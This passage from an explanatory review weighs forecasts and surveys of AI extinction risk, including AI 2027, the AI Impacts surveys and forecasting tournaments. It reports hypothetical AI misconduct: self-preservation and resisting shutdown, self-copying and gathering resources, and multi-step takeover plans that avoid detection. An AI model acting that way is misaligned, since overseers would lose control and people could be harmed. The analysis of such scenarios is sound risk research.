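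If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. They also distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it, and they expect people to keep control through ordinary measures such as monitoring, audits and limits on access. Their view is therefore an answer to the takeover argument as well as to forecasts of rapid economic change.

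The best reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. They can use a new model in their own research before they release it, and they have strong reasons to reorganize their work around it. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. If those agents eventually automate AI research, a superintelligence could arrive while most hospitals and law firms are still deciding how to use chatbots, so low adoption elsewhere wouldn't mean the danger was distant.

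This reply is convincing about where to look, but it assumes that automated research would be enough to produce a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence could get around the obstacles that slow everyone else down. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions. The Anthropic findings count against their view on the pace of research, though a normal technology could easily produce a doubling in the industry that makes it. There is still almost no evidence on how much power a superintelligence could gain in a world that had barely adopted AI.

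### Checking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed forecasts that people can already check. Published in April 2025, it is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

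The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI agents would be able to order food or edit a spreadsheet but would be too unreliable to be widely used, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this mostly right. The scenario's numbers were less accurate. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which actually reached about $20 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

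The scenario predicted that in early 2026 AI would speed up the leading company's progress on algorithms by 50%. This prediction may have been too cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by 70%, about five months ahead of the scenario.

The forecasters have moved their dates for two milestones several times, both earlier and later. The first is an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

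| When they made the forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Automated coder around 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
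| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

The note about 2027 did not define AGI, so the first row is hard to compare with the others. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

These forecasters are right to change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and they explain the changes unusually openly, but their explanations show how much depends on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

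The move to 2027 relies most on METR's study of Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. The forecasters then kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and these put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher at around February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that was this far off is a weak basis for a precise date, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 allows for a much smaller effect. However, several of the simpler methods also pointed to 2027, including some that assume no further acceleration from AI.

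### What fast progress means for extinction

In Growiec and Prettner's formula, this evidence mostly raises *p*₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives within a given period. Some people dismissed the danger only because such AI seemed a century away, and the evidence makes that argument much weaker, but time horizons don't measure a model's goals.

Time horizons are also a poor measure of how close AI is to being able to take over. Suppose a plan has ten steps, a single failure ruins it, and a model succeeds at each step half the time. The plan would work about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% reliability per step, it would work about one time in nine. A takeover might involve many steps where a mistake would alert people, which is a reason to care about reliability as much as time horizon. The odds would be much better for a model that could detect its mistakes and try again,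 or make many attempts without being caught.

Speed also matters for alignment. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want the industry to pause before building one. Automated research could also help with safety, as OpenAI hopes, but it would need to improve alignment at least as quickly as capabilities. Alignment research depends heavily on the kind of judgement that is hardest to check.

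## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Estimating the probability of extinction from safety tests and time horizons takes a good deal of judgement, and AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. In the best-known survey, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In another large survey, only about 3% named it as their greatest worry about AI. The team behind the second survey presents its result as a corrective to talk of extinction, but the two findings are compatible.

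### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which took place in October, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered each of them $50. It received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people with working addresses.

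To keep the survey short, the team gave many of the questions to only a random share of respondents. Each person saw one of three wordings of the extinction question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time period.

| Cause and period | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
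| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines turned the result into a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so someone who thought that outcome fairly likely but extinction almost impossible could honestly have answered 30%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, though she says some evidence suggests the share is low.

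The second row of the table is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the team assigned people to the questions at random, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

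### Why the mean is three times the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost exactly as in the first row of the table. If the most worried researcher answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.3% but the median would stay at 5%. Answers can be at most five points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it, so a minority of very worried people raises the mean considerably.

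The real answers varied about as much as the invented ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the real answers ran from 0% to 70%, a very large disagreement that neither the median nor the mean shows. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thought. The mean makes more sense for someone who suspects that any of the researchers might be right but can't tell which, because it takes account of how high the high answers are.

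Nearly everyone also answered a more general question. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to divide a fixed total may have discouraged very high answers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least 5% to the worst outcome.

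Respondents were less persuaded by the mechanism in the takeover argument. The survey listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking action to gain power was the only one with a median rating below an even chance. After reading a short version of Stuart Russell's argument about alignment, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI.

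### When researchers expected AI to match people

The survey used two milestones for human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2116.

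The forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are almost 70 years apart. The gap is surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it. The people who answered about occupations were first asked to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of the obstacles. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would actually replace people, although both questions were only about what would be feasible.

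Even for the same milestone, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away. When others were given a year and asked for a probability, it was 34 years away.

AI has already progressed faster than some of the forecasts. Respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI had done both by late 2026. The 2047 forecast for human-level AI comes from the same respondents, who expected much slower progress than has occurred, at least in mathematics.

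Newer figures would help. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon", and a year later Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. The field may have become more cautious, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since they could favour it because of concerns about jobs or misinformation.

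### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, argues that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take an unpaid survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. (The paper's own figure of 7.6% counts every survey started.) The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words.

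Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into topics, gives the full results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The most common topic was malicious use, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%, alignment and control to 4.0%, and disempowerment to 1.0%. Some of the answers in these last two topics would also fall under the AI Impacts wording. Because an answer could count towards up to three topics, existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together make up at most 8.4% of answers.

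People don't always worry most about the worst outcome they think possible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but is almost certain that AI-made fakes will mislead voters may well name misinformation as their greatest worry. Misinformation also ranked first in the AI Impacts survey, where 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, a larger share than for any other scenario listed.

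The two samples also seem to have had a similar general outlook. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, and in the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers don't fully support this. Someone who names misinformation could hold any view about superintelligence, and the survey's open question gave people no reason to mention a danger they considered serious but ranked second. The survey does show that most AI researchers were not preoccupied with extinction in 2024. The criticism of probabilities also seems only partly right. A headline of "5%" hides the disagreement, but the full set of answers, from 0% to 70% and beyond, shows it clearly.

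### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, about 10% of those emailed. Two-thirds were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

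Respondents who thought people could always turn AI off also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Field calls this seeing AI as a "controllable tool". Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The two views differ over roughly the first and third premises of the takeover argument, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI will be.

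The sample as a whole was more divided than either label suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable if they think the danger is real but the public debate exaggerates it. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that has since become much harder to defend.

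Field suspects that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. About 63% of the respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Much of the correlation could also come from the handful of safety researchers, who are both worried and well read on the subject.

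The survey included a small test of Field's explanation. Respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about future technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever one they read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because the reading took a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

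People who have spent years on the arguments give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. Some respondents commented that disempowerment made up most of their estimate, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

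The people polled at the summit know the subject better than almost anyone, but few would have made a career of it if they had found the arguments weak. Someone who looked into AI risk in 2015 and dismissed it as nonsense would not have been there. One person familiar with the group complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook. The poll is good evidence of what the field's leaders believe, but it can't show that studying the question leads people to higher estimates of the risk.

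### Who replies, and whether they would know

A milder form of the same problem affects every survey with a low response rate. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the AI Impacts survey. Grace replies in an FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so the questions on extinction did not drive many away. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5% as everyone else.

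That is a convincing reply to the suspicion that worried researchers flooded the survey, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that dismissive researchers stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because too many were written from a doomer's point of view. Grace replies that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that many of them probably leave before they reach the questions about extinction.

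The groups that were less likely to reply did not differ from other respondents in a consistent way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Of those who did, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women were also less likely to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often but were more worried than the rest.

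The 85% of researchers who did not respond could have changed the survey's median. If fewer than about 49% of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, the median for the whole group would drop below 5%. That is not far from the 58% of respondents who did so, so the exact median is uncertain. Whatever the nonrespondents think, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave an answer of 5% or higher. Nonresponse is a bigger concern for the London survey, which did not pay participants and heard from a much smaller share of the people it contacted.

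Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. This is true of the question with five outcomes, but not of the three versions of the extinction question. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Specifying a route would have made the question clearer, but it might also have raised the estimates, since they were higher for the version that mentioned loss of control.

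More worryingly, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. If AI researchers respond similarly, "5%" might be a vague way of saying "very unlikely". Grace doubts this. Someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny number. The researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

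AI researchers may also not be the right experts to ask. Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and the fact that answers shifted by decades with the wording supports this. An estimate of extinction depends on how capable AI will become, whether isolated communities could survive an engineered disease, and whether governments would react in time. Knowing how to train a neural network is useful for judging the first of these but much less useful for the other two.

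Grace argues that researchers are still worth asking. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. She also argues that any policy on AI already rests on someone's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Both points seem right, whether or not one believes the number itself.

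### Asking the AI models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question in the first of its three wordings. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time when they had to pick the most likely cause from a list of four.

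It would be a mistake to treat this as 241 new experts agreeing. Language models learn from much the same text, which includes articles about AI risk and the published results of surveys like this one. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Companies also train their models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, which may keep them away from both 0% and 70%. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging their answers is only as informative as averaging those of

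*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With 241 models and a correlation of just 0.5, that comes to two. Kauk himself says that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

Copying less easily explains why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But a more capable model may only have learned more of what worried people have written, or its developer may have trained it differently. Kauk suggests training models on text that leaves out the published estimates, to see whether they still give the same answers.

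## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The researchers in these surveys answered alone, and nobody rewarded them for being right. Forecasting tournaments are designed to get better answers by giving people time, opponents to argue with and money for good forecasts. In the best-known tournament on human extinction, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely, and months of argument hardly changed their minds.

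### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams, explained their numbers in writing, argued online and revised their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

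According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023), by Hadshar and the institute, gives separate medians for AI, with about 30 AI specialists as the experts.

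| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. One argument in the team discussions was that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing the millions of people who live in very remote places. RAND's researchers later identified the same obstacle to extinction.

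Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

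When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI were low.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described how forecasts changed during the debates. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger put little weight on this convergence, since news during those months could also explain it.

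The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered working with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and often waiting over a week for a reply. One participant had forgotten the original reasoning by the time replies came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of bias,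 because someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI in 2040 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

Recruitment probably affected the experts' figures too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI one of the world's most important problems. A different set of experts might have given a much lower median.

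### How accurate the short-range forecasts were

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

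The four results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', but only weakly. They would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts if each group were a single forecaster and the results were independent. They are far from independent, because all four depend on how fast the same kind of AI improves, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that figure suggests. More recent forecasts show the same pattern, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly.

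Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Neither group did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute had hoped that forecasters' short-range accuracy would show whose view of extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between their accuracy and their views. This doesn't show that the worried and unworried forecasters are equally likely to be right, because the two groups had made similar predictions for the first few years. Karger had expected that early results would not do much to separate them, because the beginning of an exponential curve can look much like a flat line.

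The check counts against the superforecasters' view of how quickly AI would improve. Someone who shared their other opinions but was now sure that AGI would exist by 2070 would presumably adopt roughly their conditional estimate of 1%. That is more than four times their original figure but well below the experts' 6%, so most of the disagreement must be about what AGI would do.

### What divides the worried from the unworried

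In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

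According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so losing control to AI would not count if a large and prosperous population survived. Some worried participants lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

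Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. The worried group said they would be less worried if it didn't happen.

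Even one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics also cared about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, among other evidence. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, and would also change their estimates a lot depending on whether major powers went to war. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were not strong cruxes for either group, so by their own account, rising time horizons alone should not have changed their minds much.

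The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

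The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps, but they did not predict that AI would be safe. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The weakest part of the sceptics' view seems to be their expectation that more than 350 years would pass between AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and AI that shapes the future. Some of them argued that AI would also need physical abilities and that people would still have to do a long list of unusual tasks, but it is hard to see why either would cause a delay of centuries.

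### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. They include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following individuals over time may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, which is difficult when each survey reaches different people.

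The ninth set of questions, from May and June 2026, included one about the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities for the slow scenario as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the rapid scenario, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

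When the experts assumed neither scenario, their median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, these figures would be consistent with about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that could agree with the experts on everything else and still reach a higher figure. The gap between the scenarios also doesn't measure the effect of speed alone, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation.

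The institute contrasts the experts' figures with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it calls a chance of human extinction. The panel estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die, so the figures measure different things whether Amodei meant extinction or something broader.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The new panel is less worried, even though AI has progressed faster than most people expected. The most likely reason is that the institute chose the experts differently. There is little evidence of how the new panel's members would have answered in 2022, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

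All three groups also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, so their low 2022 estimates for extinction probably don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

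Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, the experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Percentages and odds

The 2022 project included the experiment that casts doubt on the AI researchers' 5%. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% for all causes and 2% for AI, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than the first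 AI estimate.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so this result can't show which mattered more. In a follow-up, it removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, without having a particular probability in mind.

People can use percentages loosely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

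The much lower answers are not necessarily better. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower, even though it was supposed to cover natural causes, nuclear war, engineered disease and AI together.

Very small probabilities also need very reliable reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

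P(extinction) = P(extinction | sound) × P(sound) + P(extinction | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The same reasoning makes a p(doom) of 99.99% hard to defend, since the argument for doom may also be flawed.

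When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would completely change the conclusions. It is somewhat reassuring that the superforecasters were willing to give tiny numbers when they meant them. In the table of AI forecasts, their median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Comparisons between groups that answered in the same format should also be more reliable than the numbers themselves.

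### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasters normally earn trust by making many predictions that other people can score. A common method is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If it really does rain on 70% of such days, no other forecast has a better average score, so it pays to be honest.

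If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record a 1, so the only score a forecaster could ever receive is *p*². The best way to minimise that score is to answer 0%, whatever one believes. Survival to 2100 would do little to show which group was more accurate. The superforecasters' median implies a 99% chance of survival and the experts' implies 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.05 to 1. Forecasters also can't build up a track record on human extinction, as weather forecasters can over hundreds of days, because it can happen only once.

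In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) mocks the practice as a way of avoiding a complicated problem by making up a number. Karger, like Grace, replies that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway, and adds that writing a forecast down lets others see where they disagree. That seems right, but it is only a reason to publish the forecasts and doesn't show that they can be trusted.

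Superforecasters' records mostly cover events less than two years away, so they don't establish how accurate longer-range forecasts are. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) cites earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that political experts' forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. That research provided no direct evidence on whether forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile.

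For questions about years after 2030, the tournament's organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say, on the theory that people who can do this understand both sides. The best predictors were much less worried about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

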